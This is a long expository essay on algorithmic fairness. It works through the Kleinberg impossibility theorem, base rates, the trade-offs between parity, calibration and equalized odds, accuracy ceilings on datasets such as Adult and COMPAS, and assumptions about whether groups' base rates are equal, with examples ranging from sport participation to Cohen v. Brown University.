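Kleinberg and colleagues prove in Theorem 1.2 that if any risk assignment comes close to satisfying all three conditions, then either the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect. The closer the conditions come to holding exactly, the closer the population must be to one of these cases. The proof includes an explicit bound. If each condition holds to within 1% of the quantities compared, either the base rates differ by at most 10.5 percentage points, or positives have an average score of at least 0.895 in both groups. With a tolerance of 10%, the bound allows base rates to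 differ by 54 points, so it excludes very little. The identity is more useful for a particular score because it gives an exact total.

"Close to perfect" here refers to the average score of positives, not accuracy. If 1% of people have a disease and a test flags nobody, the test is 99% accurate, but the positives' average score is only 0.01. A classifier that gets everyone wrong is 0% accurate, but the positives' average score is 1, because everyone it labels negative is positive and the correct score for that bin is 1. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) points out this second case and restates the approximate result in terms of accuracy.

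### A fact about the population

Equal base rates are part of the theorem's conclusion, not one of its three fairness conditions. Those conditions describe a risk assignment, so a bank can change whether they hold by changing its scores. Base rates depend only on who the borrowers are and whether they repaid, so changing the scores for a given set of people and labels does not change the base rates.

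Base rates depend on which people are scored and how the label is defined. Two groups might have equal repayment rates among all adults but not among loan applicants, or equal rearrest rates within one year but not within three. Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where the labels come from. If a court trains its score on rearrests, the theorem concerns base rates of rearrest, even if the court wants to know about reoffending.

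*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when only the base rate changes. In its invented example, half of 1,000 women fail on parole, and an algorithm misclassifies 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. A group of 1,500 men has twice as many failures and the same number of successes, and both error rates stay at 40%. Among women, 60% of those predicted to fail actually fail, and 60% of those predicted to succeed actually succeed. Among men, the figures are 75% and 43%. A prediction of success is therefore much less reliable for a man, even though the algorithm's error rates are the same for both sexes.

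Berk and colleagues can make predictions of success equally reliable for men and women by retuning the algorithm for men. It then misses 20% of the men who fail, compared with 40% of the women who fail, so the error rates are no longer equal.

Favier and colleagues equate statistical parity of labels with "equal base rates" and cite the theorem for the phrase. The two conditions are the same for a yes/no label, but Favier and colleagues apply the condition to the labels of their hypothetical fair world. The theorem applies it to whatever labels the analyst has, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't suggest that a population with equal base rates is fairer than one without them.

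Kleinberg and colleagues use "statistical parity" to mean equal average scores across groups, the weaker form of prediction parity. It is easy to confuse with equal base rates because, when a score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate, so statistical parity holds exactly when base rates are equal. Without calibration, either can hold without the other. The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a fairness criterion called "base rate tracking". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires differences in the groups' average scores to reflect differences in their base rates. This is a condition on the score, which can satisfy it whether or not the base rates are equal.

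A related theorem includes label parity itself in its conclusion. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Reich and Vijaykumar replace the three conditions with two independence conditions: the label is independent of group among people with the same score, and the score is independent of group among people with the same label. The first is weaker than calibration within groups, because the share of positives at a given score need not equal that score. The second is stricter than balance, because it applies to the whole distribution of scores, not just the average.

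To prove this for a yes/no label, suppose that some score, say 0.6, includes both positives and negatives. The first statement implies that the positives with score 0.6 have the same group make-up as the negatives with score 0.6. The second implies that the positives with score 0.6 have the same group make-up as all positives, and likewise for the negatives. All positives therefore have the same group make-up as all negatives, which is label parity. If instead no score includes both positives and negatives, the score separates them perfectly.

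Reich and Vijaykumar also point out that the theorem applies to a single output that must meet both conditions. They instead require the scores to be calibrated and the yes/no decisions, made by applying a threshold to those scores, to have equal error rates. These requirements can both be met in some cases even when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a stronger impossibility result by Stewart and colleagues, who proved that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

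### Why the label has to be yes/no

The theorem doesn't hold for every label with more than two values. Elzayn and Goldin give a counterexample with an outcome spread evenly between 0 and 1, which we can think of as an exam mark. The predictor's only input is whether a person's mark is in the upper or lower half, so it predicts 0.75 for the upper half and 0.25 for the lower. Suppose Group 1 makes up 90% of the people in the upper half and 10% of those in the lower half, and that within each half marks don't depend on group.

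Group 1 then has an average mark of 0.7 and Group 2 an average of 0.3. The predictions are imperfect but satisfy the natural extensions of all three conditions. In both groups, people in the upper half of the mark scale average 0.75 and people in the lower half average 0.25, so the predictions are calibrated within groups. People with the same mark get the same prediction regardless of group, so balance holds at every mark.

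This can't happen with a yes/no label. If everyone with the same label gets the same score, the score either separates positives from negatives or is the same for everybody. With exam marks, a predictor can put people in the correct half and still be wrong about their exact marks. Elzayn and Goldin identify two conditions that restore the impossibility. One is that Group 1's share of the population changes in only one direction as marks rise, which is true in the example. The other is that average predictions for two marks never differ by more than the marks themselves. The example violates this at the midpoint, where a tiny difference in marks changes the prediction from 0.25 to 0.75.

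### What equal base rates do not guarantee

Equal base rates guarantee that at least one score satisfies all three conditions, the one that is the same for everybody. That score is useless to a lender because it doesn't distinguish between borrowers. Equal base rates remove one obstacle to satisfying the conditions with a more informative score, but others remain.

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) gives an example in which each person in two rooms gets a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and the score is the number on the label. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in exactly these proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

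The score is calibrated within both rooms, but it violates both balance conditions. People who get heads have an average score of 0.69 in Room A and 0.52 in Room B. People who get tails average 0.31 and 0.48. Both rooms are on the line y = 1 − x, but at different points because Room A's coins are easier to predict.

The example is artificial, and Hedden grants that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar risk distributions. But the underlying problem is common. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that error rates depend on the whole shape of a group's risk distribution, and the base rate is only the average of that distribution.

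We can repair the score for the two rooms with a method from Kleinberg and colleagues. They prove that when base rates are equal, an informative score satisfying all three conditions exists if and only if there are two informative calibrated scores, where one gives positives in the first group an average score at least as high as positives in the second, and the other does the reverse. Mixing the two scores at random in the right proportion then makes the averages equal.

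The coin labels favour Room A in this sense. If we give everyone in Room A a score of 0.5 and keep the labels in Room B, people who get heads average 0.5 in Room A and 0.52 in Room B, so this score favours Room B. The right mixture uses the labels for about 11% of Room A, chosen at random, and gives the other 89% a score of 0.5. Heads then average 0.52 in both rooms and tails average 0.48. All three conditions hold, but only because the procedure discards most of the information in Room A's labels.

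Kleinberg and colleagues show that if the procedure must give everyone with the same features the same score, even deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. They left open whether an efficient method can find the most accurate solution when the procedure may randomize.

A predictor can also fail simply because its data is incomplete. Sports enthusiasts make up 60% of both the men and the women, but suppose a predictor of enthusiasm has data only on football, which more men than women follow, and flags everyone who follows it.

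| | Flagged | Share of enthusiasts found | Share of the unflagged who are enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 45% | 75% | 27% |
| 1,000 women | 15% | 25% | 53% |

The predictor flags 450 of the 600 male enthusiasts but only 150 of the 600 female ones. The false positive rate is zero for both sexes because every football fan is a sports enthusiast. The true positive rates differ by 50 percentage points, so the predictor violates equalized odds. It also violates prediction parity, with a gap of 30 percentage points, although the labels satisfy parity exactly.

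The result is similar if the predictor gives scores. Football fans get 1, and everyone else gets 0.43, the share of enthusiasts among people who don't follow football. The scores are calibrated over the whole population but not within each group, because that share is 0.27 for men and 0.53 for women. Balance for the positive class also fails, since male enthusiasts have an average score of 0.86 and female enthusiasts 0.57. Balance for the negative class holds, because everyone who follows neither sport gets 0.43.

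Elzayn and Goldin's identity still applies. With equal base rates, it requires the weighted total of the violations to be zero, but none of them has to be small. The imbalance among enthusiasts contributes about 0.043 and the miscalibration about −0.043. For the coins, the imbalance among heads cancels the imbalance among tails.

This population satisfies both exceptions in the theorem, since the base rates are equal and the sport a person follows determines whether they are an enthusiast. The predictor fails because it has no data on volleyball. With that data, it could identify every enthusiast of either sex.

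## What must a predictor give up to satisfy parity when base rates differ?

A lottery satisfies prediction parity whatever the base rates are, because it selects the same share of every group. To do better than a lottery, a predictor has to distinguish people who have the positive label from people who don't. If the groups' base rates differ, parity then conflicts with calibration, with equalized odds, and with the two balance conditions taken together. Parity also limits how accurate the predictor can be.

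### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg and colleagues note that statistical parity, by which they mean equal average scores, conflicts with calibration when base rates differ, because a calibrated score's average in each group equals the group's base rate. The bank in the previous section has average scores of 0.5 and 0.3 for its two groups. To make them equal, it would have to overstate one group's chances of repaying or understate the other's.

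The other remark is that parity conflicts with the two balance conditions together. Suppose that negatives have an average score of x and positives an average score of y in both groups. A group with base rate p then has an average score of (1 − p)x + py, so the averages of two groups with base rates p₁ and p₂ differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(y − x).

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when x = y, an exception Kleinberg and colleagues don't mention. For example, if the bank gave every borrower a score of 0.4, the score would satisfy parity and both balance conditions despite base rates of 50% and 30%. But it would be miscalibrated in both groups and useless for choosing borrowers.

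Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that parity is a central goal in some settings and a legal requirement in others, but they consider it "often neither feasible nor desirable" for classification and risk assessment more broadly.

### Equalized odds

A yes/no predictor selects some of the positives, at the true positive rate (TPR), and some of the negatives, at the false positive rate (FPR). In a group with base rate p, the share of people it selects is therefore

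TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

(TPR − FPR)(p₁ − p₂).

A predictor that satisfies equalized odds has a parity gap of zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, the predictor is no more likely to select positives than negatives, so it does no better than chance. For a perfect predictor, TPR − FPR is 1 and the parity gap equals the gap in base rates. So when base rates differ, predictors that satisfy equalized odds have larger parity gaps if they separate positives from negatives better.

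Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak illustrate the conflict with an invented bank that receives too many mortgage applications to examine them all. The bank examines only the applicants whom a classifier selects as likely to repay on time. Among all applicants, 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time (a base rate of 33%), as would 200 of the 2,000 young workers (10%). The table shows four ways the classifier could perform.

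| | TPR, experienced | TPR, young | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | Preselected, experienced | Preselected, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | 34% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 10% | 26% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 45% | 80% | 30% | 30% | 35% | 35% |

Classifier A satisfies both parity and equalized odds, but it is equivalent to a lottery. Of the applicants it preselects, a third of the experienced workers and a tenth of the young ones would repay, the same shares as among all applicants in each group. Classifier B is informative and satisfies equalized odds, so it has a parity gap of 0.4 × 23.3 = 9.3 percentage points.

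Classifiers C and D are informative and satisfy parity, but each violates one of the two conditions of equalized odds. C preselects 26% of the young workers who would default and 10% of the experienced ones. Bargh and colleagues describe this as favoring the young, but whether it does depends on what happens after preselection. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) note in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, citing Liu and colleagues, that a loan can harm a borrower who goes on to default. D preselects 80% of the young workers who would repay and 45% of the experienced ones.

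The conflict would remain even if the bank knew exactly who would repay. If it had to preselect 30% of each group, it would preselect 1,800 experienced workers and turn away at least 200 others who would repay. It would also preselect 600 young workers, at least 400 of whom would default. The TPR would be at most 90% for experienced workers and the FPR at least 22% for young workers, whereas perfect prediction requires a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in both groups.

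### What Bargh and colleagues recommend

Bargh and colleagues examine Dutch practice, where auditors often test for prediction parity by comparing a group's share of the people selected with its share of the population. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends this comparison in its framework for assessing risk profiling, which doesn't explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. Investigators have also used it to study student grants and the overrepresentation of minorities in the criminal justice system.

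They recommend that auditors examine base rates before enforcing parity or drawing conclusions from it, because a classifier can satisfy parity with unequal error rates, as C does, or violate it with equal error rates, as B does. They consider parity irrelevant where only error rates matter, which Bargh and colleagues suggest may be true of judicial decisions. An organization that must satisfy both parity and equal error rates has to select people at random unless society removes the causes of the difference in base rates.

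They also advise auditors to check the population an organization's classifier is used on, as well as the training and test data. A classifier that doesn't use group membership and has the same error rates in both groups will still produce a parity gap if base rates differ between the groups in that population.

This advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because auditors who rely on parity often lack the true outcomes needed to calculate base rates. Bargh and colleagues suggest at least estimating whether an imbalance is likely. Past records may be a poor basis for this estimate. A bank, for example, observes repayment only for the applicants it lent to. Lending to a random sample of applicants would reveal the base rates, but the bank would have to accept more defaults.

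### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that 60% of a group has the positive label but a predictor selects only 50%. Even if everyone it selects is positive, it misses 10% of the group. In general, a predictor that selects a share q of a group with base rate p must misclassify at least |p − q| of its members. Under parity, q is the same for both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least

|p₁ − q| + |p₂ − q| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

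The average of the two groups' accuracies can therefore be at most 1 minus half the gap in base rates. Yeom and Tschantz prove this as their Theorem 2 and construct a predictor that reaches the limit. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the limit is 90%. The best predictor can reach it at any selection rate between the two base rates, but the rate chosen determines how the errors are divided between the groups.

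| Share selected in each group | Best accuracy, Group 1 (base rate 60%) | Best accuracy, Group 2 (base rate 40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 100% | 80% | 90% |

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) states the same limit in terms of errors. Under parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates, so at least one group must have an error rate of half the gap or more. If everyone in one group is positive and everyone in the other is negative, accuracy averaged over the two groups can't exceed 50% under parity.

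Both bounds give the two groups equal weight, regardless of their size. Yeom and Tschantz chose this measure because a predictor can score well on ordinary accuracy by doing well on the larger group at the expense of the smaller one. If Group 1 made up 95% of the population in the example, selecting 60% of each group could give an overall accuracy of 99%, even though accuracy in Group 2 would be at most 80%.

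A predictor can be more accurate under approximate parity than under exact parity. Zhao and Gordon show that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the gap in base rates minus the gap in positive prediction rates. For example, if the base rates are 60% and 40%, an employer that aims only for the ratio of 0.8 in the 80 percent rule could select 60% of Group 1 and 48% of Group 2. The error rates would then add up to at least 8 percentage points, instead of 20 under exact parity, and the maximum average accuracy across the two groups would rise from 90% to 96%.

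For a label with more than two values, Yeom and Tschantz replace the gap in base rates with the total variation distance between the groups' label distributions. Among the 300 borrowers at the beginning, the groups had equal repayment rates, so parity does not limit how accurately repayment can be predicted. But when the bank separated defaulters who later settled from those who never paid, the distance was 0.2. A predictor of all three outcomes that satisfies parity therefore has an average accuracy of at most 90%.

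*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) extends the bound to numerical labels. Under parity, the average absolute errors in the two groups must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between the groups' label distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's labels would have to change to match the other group's distribution. For example, if income is $5,000 higher in Group 1 than in Group 2 at every percentile, the distance is $5,000, so the two average errors must add up to at least $5,000.

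### Base rates in widely used datasets

Researchers have tested many fairness methods on Adult, 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The label is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women in Zhao and Gordon's version of the data. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports base rates for Census-Income, a larger dataset with a similar label, and for German credit, which classifies 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts needed to calculate base rates for COMPAS, and defines recidivism as a new arrest within two years.

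| Dataset and label | Groups | Base rates | Gap (percentage points) | Ceiling on average accuracy under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income over $50,000 | Men, women | 31.0%, 11.3% | 19.7 | 90% |
| Census-Income: income over $50,000 | Men, women | 10.0%, 2.5% | 7.5 | 96% |
| Census-Income: income over $50,000 | White, non-white | 6.7%, 3.2% | 3.5 | 98% |
| German credit: bad risk | Women, men | 35.2%, 27.7% | 7.5 | 96% |
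| German credit: bad risk | Aged 25 or under, over 25 | 42.1%, 27.2% | 14.9 | 93% |
| COMPAS: new arrest | Black, white | 51.4%, 39.4% | 12.1 | 94% |

The ceiling on accuracy under parity depends on the difference between the base rates, not their ratio. Men are four times as likely as women to have the positive label in Census-Income and less than three times as likely in Adult, yet Census-Income has the higher ceiling because high incomes are rare among both sexes, which keeps the difference small. A high ceiling can still leave little room to improve on a predictor that gives everyone the same label. Labeling everyone in Census-Income a low earner satisfies parity and has an average accuracy of 94%, so the best predictor under parity can improve on it by only 2.5 points.

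Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) show in *Retiring Adult* that the accuracy lost by satisfying parity depends heavily on the income threshold that defines the label. They reconstructed the data behind the Adult dataset with exact incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Achieving parity reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000, close to the median income, than near $50,000. A likely reason is that few people in any group earned more than $50,000, which limits the gap in base rates. An income of $50,000 was at the 88th percentile for black people and the 89th for women.

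Ding and colleagues also created several new datasets from census data. One of them, ACSIncome, is meant to replace Adult. It has about 1.7 million records for 2018 and keeps the $50,000 threshold. About 37% of the people in it earned more than that, compared with 25% in Adult. When Ding and colleagues applied fairness methods to each state separately, the effects on accuracy and parity varied greatly between states.

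The base rates in a standard dataset can also be wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica had removed people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not been arrested again, which wrongly kept 998 recidivists in the data. Without them, the overall recidivism rate falls from 45% to 36%, and the rates for black and white defendants fall to 43% and 30%. The mistake had inflated both groups' rates by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changes and the highest accuracy possible under parity is still about 94%.

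### The cost in practice

The ceiling applies to the best possible predictor. A real predictor may already be well below it, in which case the theorem doesn't determine whether parity will reduce its accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset illustrates this. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to predict each person's sex from the first network's internal representation of the data. They penalized the first network when the second was accurate, and varied the weight of the penalty.

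Without the penalty, average accuracy was about 86% and the parity gap was 18.9 points. A moderate penalty reduced the gap to 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by only one point. With ten times that penalty, accuracy fell by a further three points, but the gap shrank only to 2.8. Zhao and Gordon present the results as confirming their theory. The results are consistent with it, but the network was below the 90% ceiling even without the penalty, so the bound didn't make any of the accuracy loss necessary. The loss must have come from the limits of the features and the training method.

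Zhao and Gordon also prove that making the internal representation similar across groups can bring the groups' error rates closer together if the labels have little noise and the best decision rule is similar in each group. This could partly compensate for a loss of accuracy. The benefit was small on the Adult dataset, where the error rates of men and women differed by 11.5 points without the penalty and by 11.2 points with the largest penalty.

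COMPAS is much further below its accuracy ceiling. If we count a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest, as ProPublica did, the predictions were correct for 64% of black defendants and 67% of white defendants. The score flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, a 24-point gap, twice the gap in base rates. By the formula for equalized odds, the gap would have been only 3 to 4 points if both groups had had the black defendants' error rates, or both had had the white defendants'. The other 20 or so points come from the difference in error rates, so a court could have reduced the gap a great deal before the accuracy ceiling became relevant.

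### Accuracy against which labels?

All the ceilings in the table apply to accuracy measured against recorded labels, so they show how much accuracy a predictor must give up for parity only if those labels are right. Zhao and Gordon define error against the labels in the data. Yeom and Tschantz define accuracy against the construct, such as actual reoffending, and the gap in their theorem is the difference between the groups' base rates for that construct. If those base rates are equal, parity does not limit accuracy in their sense, however much the recorded base rates differ.

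Suppose 60% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch every reoffender in Group 1 and only two thirds of those in Group 2. The recorded base rates are then 60% and 40%. A predictor that correctly predicted who reoffends would satisfy parity, but its average accuracy against the records would be 90%, because it would appear wrong about the 20% of Group 2 who reoffended without being caught. A predictor that matched the records exactly would appear 100% accurate, but its average accuracy about actual reoffending would be 90%.

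How far we can trust recorded labels depends on what they record. Bargh and colleagues consider it realistic to treat loan repayment as objective, since the label records whether the person paid on time. They are more cautious about past hiring decisions, which may have been discriminatory. Rearrest is also a doubtful label. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. If so, the 12-point gap in the COMPAS data may overstate the difference in reoffending, and the true ceiling on accuracy may be higher than 94%.

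## What reasons are there to suppose that base rates are equal?

The accuracy ceilings in the previous section depend on how much the groups' true base rates differ, which is often unknown. Some researchers therefore assume that the true rates are equal, as Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl do in their work on learning from biased data. Saying that base rates are equal can mean any of four claims, and each needs its own kind of support.

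| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates are equal | Counts from a large sample | A gap too large for sampling error to explain |
| Rates of the construct are equal | A better measure of the construct, or evidence that recording errors explain the whole gap | A gap that remains after correcting the errors |
| Rates would be equal in a just world | An account of what causes the gap and why those causes are unjust | A cause of the gap that would persist in a just world |
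| We should presume equal rates until someone shows otherwise | An argument about who has the evidence and which mistakes cost more | Cases where the presumption does more harm than good |

In the intensive-care example from the first section, 40% of each group had high recorded costs, but 50% of one group needed care and only 40% of the other did. Suppose the first group's extra need came from polluted air in the neighbourhoods where its members had been forced to live. The recorded rates are equal and the rates of the construct, need for care, are unequal, but the rates of need might be equal in a just world.

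The "fair world" that Favier and colleagues describe can be read as a world where labels match the construct or as a world that is just. In their health care example, the label in the fair world is a patient's true health status. A hospital with perfect diagnoses would know this for every patient, but the patients' health could still reflect bad housing or dangerous work. Correcting the records would therefore recover the construct, but it would not show how healthy people would be in a just world.

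### Lotteries, ignorance and small samples

Random assignment is the clearest reason to expect equal base rates. If a school allocates places by lottery, about the same share of winners and losers should come from poor families, because nothing about the children affected the draw. A child's sex is also nearly random with respect to the parents' circumstances, at least where parents don't select for sex, so about the same share of newborn girls and boys should have parents with above-average incomes.

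This reasoning doesn't extend to race, because children tend to share both their parents' race and their parents' economic position. It also doesn't extend to most labels for adults. By the time people apply for jobs or loans, years of physical development, family life, schooling and work may have produced differences between men and women.

Ignorance is a much weaker reason. If we have no idea which of two groups has the higher rate, our best guess of the difference may be zero, but the rates probably still differ. Suppose the difference is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 points in one direction to 20 points in the other. The average difference is then zero, but the average size of the gap is 10 points, and there is only a 5% chance that the rates are within 1 point of each other.

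Finding no significant gap in a small sample is also weak evidence that base rates are equal. With 100 people in each group and base rates near 60%, a standard significance test would miss a true gap of 10 percentage points more often than it would detect it. To support equality, a study has to rule out gaps large enough to matter, which usually takes thousands of people.

### Two assumptions about what data measure

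Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, gave names to two common assumptions about the construct. They place each person in a construct space, which contains the qualities that ought to matter for a decision, and an observed space, which contains the measurements the decision maker has. For example, a college might care about an applicant's grit but have only a questionnaire score. Each space has a distance that measures how similar two people are for the decision.

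"What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the construct space and the observed space are nearly the same. Formally, the distance between any two people changes by at most a small ε from the first space to the second. For college admissions, this means that some combination of test scores and school grades accurately reflects how applicants compare in true ability.

"We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups look nearly the same in the construct space. It requires the Wasserstein distance (which the previous section used for incomes) between any two groups to be less than some small ε. Individuals within a group can still differ greatly.

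One assumption is about measurement and the other is about people, so both can be true. If they are, the groups will also look nearly the same in the data. A large recorded gap shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one.

Friedler and colleagues cite research in which verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, functioned differently for African American students. This is evidence against "what you see is what you get", but it doesn't establish that the groups are equal. If a test's flaws account for 8 points of a 20-point gap, 12 points remain. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that biased measurement can add to a real difference. They say people who suspect such bias often assume equality because they can't observe the construct.

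### Equal, or treated as equal

Friedler and colleagues interpret "we're all equal" in two ways. The first is the factual claim that the groups have the same distribution of the construct. The second is that the groups differ, but a decision maker should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and colleagues use a single axiom for both interpretations because the mathematics is the same.

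A better test of ability could refute the factual claim that two groups have equal ability, but not a decision to disregard differences in ability due to schooling. That decision needs a moral argument and evidence that schooling caused the differences. The distinction also affects teaching. If two groups of students are equally prepared and the test is wrong, a college can admit them at equal rates and teach them in the same way. If one group's schools didn't offer calculus, the college can still admit the groups at equal rates, but it will have to teach some of its students calculus.

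The age at which the groups are assumed to be equal also matters. Two groups could easily have equal potential at birth but unequal knowledge at 18. A college could select applicants for their achievement at the time of admission or for their potential at birth. Friedler and colleagues connect this choice with the economist John Roemer, who holds that people should be held responsible for their efforts but not for the circumstances of their birth. On this view, a society has to decide up to what age it should compensate for unequal circumstances.

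Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in the construct space, a procedure that gives them similar decisions is non-discriminatory by the paper's definition. If the groups aren't equal, the same procedure can discriminate against the group that would perform better by giving its members worse decisions than their abilities warrant.

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man who doesn't get an interview then complains that women with very similar qualifications did. Binns argues that such conflicts usually come from unstated moral and empirical assumptions. If the employer's records understate women's abilities, those women are better qualified than they appear, and the complaint fails. If the records are accurate, the employer needs a reason to disregard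 them.

### Three conditions called "We're All Equal"

Later authors have used the name for different conditions, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing their results.

| Source | What the condition covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Friedler and colleagues | All the constructs relevant to a decision | Nearly the same distribution in every group |
| Yeom and Tschantz | The construct that a model should predict | Independence from group |
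| Favier and colleagues | The label in the fair world | Independence from group among people with the same features |

Yeom and Tschantz use the name to mean label parity of the construct, which is the same as equal base rates when the construct is yes/no. Favier and colleagues use it to mean parity given the features, which can hold even when base rates differ, as in the earlier example of job offers to graduates and non-graduates.

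Friedler and colleagues' version doesn't guarantee nearly equal base rates either, because it is only approximate. Suppose everyone in Group 1 has an ability of 60.1 and everyone in Group 2 an ability of 59.9. The groups are only 0.2 apart, but if the label is "ability of at least 60", their base rates are 100% and 0%. If the distance between the groups were exactly zero, any label that depends only on the constructs would have the same base rate in both.

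### How much of a recorded gap is real?

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither "we're all equal" nor "what you see is what you get" is likely to be true in practice. They propose a hybrid worldview in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real. If Y′ is the construct and Y the recorded label, both with two values, the assumption is

|P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 2)| = α × |P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 2)|,

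where α is between 0 and 1. For labels with more values, total variation distance replaces the absolute differences. If α is 0, the groups are equal in the construct. If the records are perfectly accurate, α is 1.

The corresponding test allows a model's predictions to have a parity gap of at most α times the recorded gap. If α is 0, the test is prediction parity. Yeom and Tschantz want to prevent "disparity amplification", which occurs when the predictions differ more between the groups than the construct does.

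Suppose the recorded base rates are 60% and 40% and half of the gap is real, so the groups' base rates on the construct differ by 10 points. An auditor who assumes none of the gap is real will demand equal predictions, which limits the model's average accuracy about the construct to at most 95%. An auditor who assumes all of it is real will accept a 20-point gap in the predictions, twice the real difference. Setting α too low reduces accuracy, and setting it too high permits disparity amplification.

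Yeom and Tschantz suggest determining α through "social research and public dialogue". Research is the right method if α is the share of a gap that is real, since public discussion can't establish how many people reoffended without being caught. Discussion is more useful if α is a decision about how much of a real gap a court or college should disregard, rather than an estimate of something in the data.

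The hybrid restricts the size of the real gap but not its direction, so recorded rates of 60% and 40% are compatible with true rates of 40% and 60% when α is 1. Because α can't exceed 1, the hybrid also rules out a real gap larger than the recorded one. No value of α fits the intensive-care example, where the recorded gap was zero and the real gap was 10 points.

### Are men and women equally interested in sport?

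The earlier figures for sports enthusiasts were invented to give men and women equal base rates. In real data, whether the rates are equal depends heavily on how researchers define interest in sports.

Beth Dietz-Uhler and colleagues surveyed American college students for *Sex Differences in Sport Fan Behavior and Reasons for Being a Sport Fan* (2000). About as many women as men considered themselves sports fans, so that label came close to parity. But the men identified more strongly as fans and spent more time watching sport and talking about it.

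The most extensive comparison of sports participation by sex is *A Sex Difference in the Predisposition for Physical Competition* (2012), by Robert Deaner and colleagues. They combined a national survey of how Americans spend their time, observations in public parks, and figures for intramural sport, which colleges organize for their own students.

| Data | Activity | Women's share of participation |
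|---|---|---|
| Time-use survey of 112,000 people, one day each | Exercise | 51% |
| | All sports | 24% |
| | Team sports | 20% |
| Observations at 41 public parks | Exercise | 37% |
| | Individual sports | 19% |
| | Team sports | 10% |
| Registrations at 34 colleges | Intramural sports | 26% |

These are shares of the participants, so we have to compare them with women's share of the population, which is about half. In the time-use survey, exercise is close to parity. For all sports, a share of 24% means men took part at roughly three times the rate of women.

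None of these labels is the same as interest. Two people who follow sport equally closely may not be equally likely to call themselves fans, and someone who wants to play may have no team to join or no free evenings. Deaner and colleagues found similar differences between men and women among younger and older people, and no sign that the gap had narrowed at nine colleges with historical data. They interpret this as evidence that men are more predisposed to competitive sport, since younger women had grown up with far more opportunities to play.

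In American high school sport, however, the girls' share of participants rose from 7% in 1971–72 to 42% in 2023–24. The National Federation of State High School Associations counted about 294,000 girls and 3.67 million boys in the first year, and 3.42 million girls and 4.64 million boys in the second, counting students once for each sport they played. A fixed lack of interest among girls can't explain a nearly twelvefold increase in their numbers. But the increase doesn't establish that girls and boys would play at equal rates if they had equal opportunities, because a gap remains and the figures don't show its cause.

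### *Cohen v. Brown University*

In *Cohen v. Brown University* (1996), an American appeals court had to decide how to treat unequal interest in sport between men and women. In 1991 Brown withdrew university funding from four varsity teams: women's gymnastics, women's volleyball, men's golf and men's water polo. Female athletes sued under Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. In 1993–94, women made up 51% of Brown's undergraduates but only 38% of its 897 varsity athletes. About 20% of the men and 12% of the women played on a varsity team.

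Federal policy let a university comply by offering places roughly in proportion to enrolment, showing a continuing history of expanding its programme for the underrepresented sex, or fully accommodating that sex's interests and abilities. Brown argued that women were less interested in sport than men, and that it only had to satisfy the same proportion of each sex's interest. On Brown's approach, if 600 men and 300 women wanted to play, a university could offer 400 places to men and 200 to women, turning away 100 women even though women already had fewer places.

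The court rejected the argument two to one. It reasoned that interest and ability "rarely develop in a vacuum" but depend on opportunity and experience. Statistics about women's lower interest might therefore measure the effects of the discrimination that Title IX was meant to end. The majority also took the growth of women's sport since 1972 as evidence against Brown's explanation. Judge Juan Torruella dissented, objecting that the majority's approach amounted to a quota.

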